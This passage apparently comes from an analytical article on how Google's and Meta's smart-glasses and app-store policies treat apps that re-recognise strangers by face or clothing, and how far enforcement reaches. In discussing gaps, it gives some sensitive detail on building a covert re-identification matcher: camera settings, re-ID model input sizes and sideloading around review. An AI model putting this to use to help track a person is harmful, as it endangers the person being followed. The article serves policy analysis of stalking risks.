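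Google Play's general rules still apply. Google's *Developer Program Policy* forbids apps that "contain or facilitate threats, harassment, or bullying". A reviewer could use this rule against an app marketed for following an ex-girlfriend, but probably not against one that offers to remember the people you meet.

Meta's developer policy, updated on September 22, 2026, is the widest of the three. It forbids apps to use the glasses for "unique identification of people based on physical characteristics", and it lists voices and faces only as examples, so other characteristics could also count. An app could break this rule without learning anyone's name. A matcher that relies on build would probably break it, because build is a physical characteristic, but one that relies only on a green coat would not. Article 9 of the GDPR raises much the same uncertainty, and the test of blurring faces and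 swapping clothes would help resolve both.

Two other bans in Meta's policy don't depend on how the matching works:

- Apps may not "surreptitiously collect recognizable audio or video content". The man's app does collect video of the woman without her knowledge, if only for a moment. His defense would be that it keeps only embeddings, which nobody could recognize by looking at them.
- Developers may not encourage "analyzing people in a user's surroundings to facilitate unwanted approaches or interactions". This describes his purpose almost exactly, whether the app uses her face or her coat. It fits less well if he wants only to learn her routine and never comes near her, though the policy's broader ban on facilitating harassment might cover that.

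| Rule | App that names strangers by face | App that recognizes a face again, without a name | App that recognizes clothes again, without a name |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google Glass, 2013 | Banned | Banned | Unclear |
| Google Play, 2026 | Banned in real time | Unclear | Allowed, unless it facilitates harassment |
| Meta, September 2026 | Banned, with exceptions | Probably banned, with exceptions | Allowed, unless it collects video covertly or helps with unwanted approaches |

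Meta grants exceptions for particular uses, including accessibility apps, if developers get its approval first. This would let a blind wearer's glasses announce a friend, the use that campaigners want to keep, but it also makes Meta the judge of which matchers are acceptable. The policy binds developers building on Meta's platform, and nothing in it suggests that it would have stopped NameTag, Meta's own face-recognition feature. Izadi told CNN that Google does not intend to give its glasses facial recognition, now or later, but that commitment covers only faces.

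An app store could cover all the cases in the table by banning apps from telling a user, without a person's agreement, that the person has appeared again, whatever features the apps use to recognize them. The ban would need an exception for linking sightings within a single visit, so that home-camera apps could still merge alerts about the gardener. Enforcing the ban would be harder than writing it, because reviewers would have to work out what an app stores about people and for how long.

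### What enforcement can reach

App review is the first obstacle for anyone who wants to publish a matcher. Google banned 80,000 developer accounts, according to Help Net Security's *Google cleans house, bans 80,000 developer accounts from the Play Store*, so a ban is a real threat to a company that depends on its listing. But reviewers, much like model hosts, have trouble recognizing a matcher, because an embedding network of a few megabytes looks ordinary inside a camera app and its developer can describe it as a way to group photos.

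Permissions don't help the woman, because the wearer grants them. According to Google's *Request hardware permissions for audio glasses and display glasses*, the wearer allows an app to use the glasses' camera through a dialog on the phone. Once he does, an app running on the phone can take pictures from the glasses. For computer vision, Google's *Use a projected context to access hardware on audio glasses* recommends video of 640 by 480 pixels at 10 frames a second. Google designed these settings for ordinary apps, but they also suit a matcher well. A woman in view for eight seconds would appear in about 80 frames. If she filled half the height of the picture, she would be about 240 pixels tall, close to the 256 that many re-ID networks take.

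The man could also install the app without using the store. Developers need to run unfinished apps on their own devices, so platforms allow this, and someone building a tool for himself looks the same as someone testing a product. Meta's policy forbids his app even if he never publishes it. But to enforce the policy, Meta would have to find out what the app does, which is difficult because the matching happens on his phone.

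Google is making it harder to install Android apps from outside official channels. Since September 30, the company says, people in Brazil, Indonesia, Singapore and Thailand have been able to install an app from a participating store on a certified Android device only if a verified developer has registered it. This requirement and a more cumbersome process for installing other apps go worldwide in January (Simons, 2026, *New Play Store requirements force app developers to publish their addresses online*). Google Play also requires developers who offer apps in Europe and the United Kingdom to publish a phone number and a physical address, which worries people who work from home. Both measures would make it riskier to sell a stalking app, because the police or a victim's lawyer could find the seller. They add little protection against someone who writes his own app and is willing to click through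 the warnings.

Google and Meta can also act against the wearer. Before using Google's glasses, he needs an adult's Google account and has to accept terms that forbid covering the light, filming in sensitive places and filming people without their consent, according to Pogorelec. If he breaks the terms, Google may switch off his glasses. But a sensor that can detect a covered light can't detect that the woman objects. She could complain, but only if she knew whose glasses they were. Meta had disabled thousands of cameras by September, all on glasses whose light showed tampering, which is the only kind of misuse the glasses can report by themselves.

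All these measures depend on a device maker or app store controlling the user's access to the camera. Someone can point a webcam out of a window and connect it to a computer running OSNet without an app store, a permission dialog, an account or an indicator light. Cheap smart glasses from lesser-known brands may also lack the protections that Meta and Google have built in. These companies can't control cameras and computers they don't sell, and a general-purpose computer has to run the programs its owner chooses.

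### How much casual misuse they prevent

The usual reply is that most people use products as they come. Few men who want to track a stranger will connect a webcam to a neural network, and most will do nothing if no app offers the feature. Front-door locks don't stop professional burglars either, but people still find them worth fitting. The tampering estimate offers some support, since it suggests that nearly all wearers leave the light alone even though sellers advertise ways to disable it.

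There is a good case for controls on glasses and app stores, even if they don't stop everyone. Misuse by strangers is often opportunistic, as the videos of men approaching women suggest, and a feature in a popular product would reach millions of people who would never have looked for it. A store ban also stops companies from advertising the ability, which may matter as much as keeping the software out of the store.

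Still, the estimate is weak evidence about casual misuse in general, because it counts people who altered the hardware, and the men in many covert videos may not have needed to. Building a matcher is also getting easier. The parts are free, and an AI coding assistant can write the short script that connects them for someone who can't program.

The argument is weakest for former partners, because the product they are most likely to misuse is a home camera with a familiar-faces feature, which already recognizes people. The camera's owner doesn't need to get around any control, since the company advertises recognition as a feature, and rules about glasses don't apply to the camera.

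Camera makers could limit this feature without removing it, for example by requiring a person to stand in front of the camera and agree before the owner can turn on alerts about them. Setting up face unlock on a phone works similarly, with the owner turning their head for the camera. This requirement would stop an owner from adding strangers on the sidewalk or building a profile from old photographs. The camera could still merge alerts about people who had not agreed, as long as it never notified the owner that a particular person had returned.

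A former wife may have agreed to a profile while she still lived in the house, and it would keep working after the separation unless it expired or she could delete it from her own phone. A maker could offer both expiry and deletion, and neither requires anyone to monitor the camera. An abuser could still switch to free software, but he would then have to deliberately set up what his camera now does by default, and a prosecutor could use that as evidence of intent.
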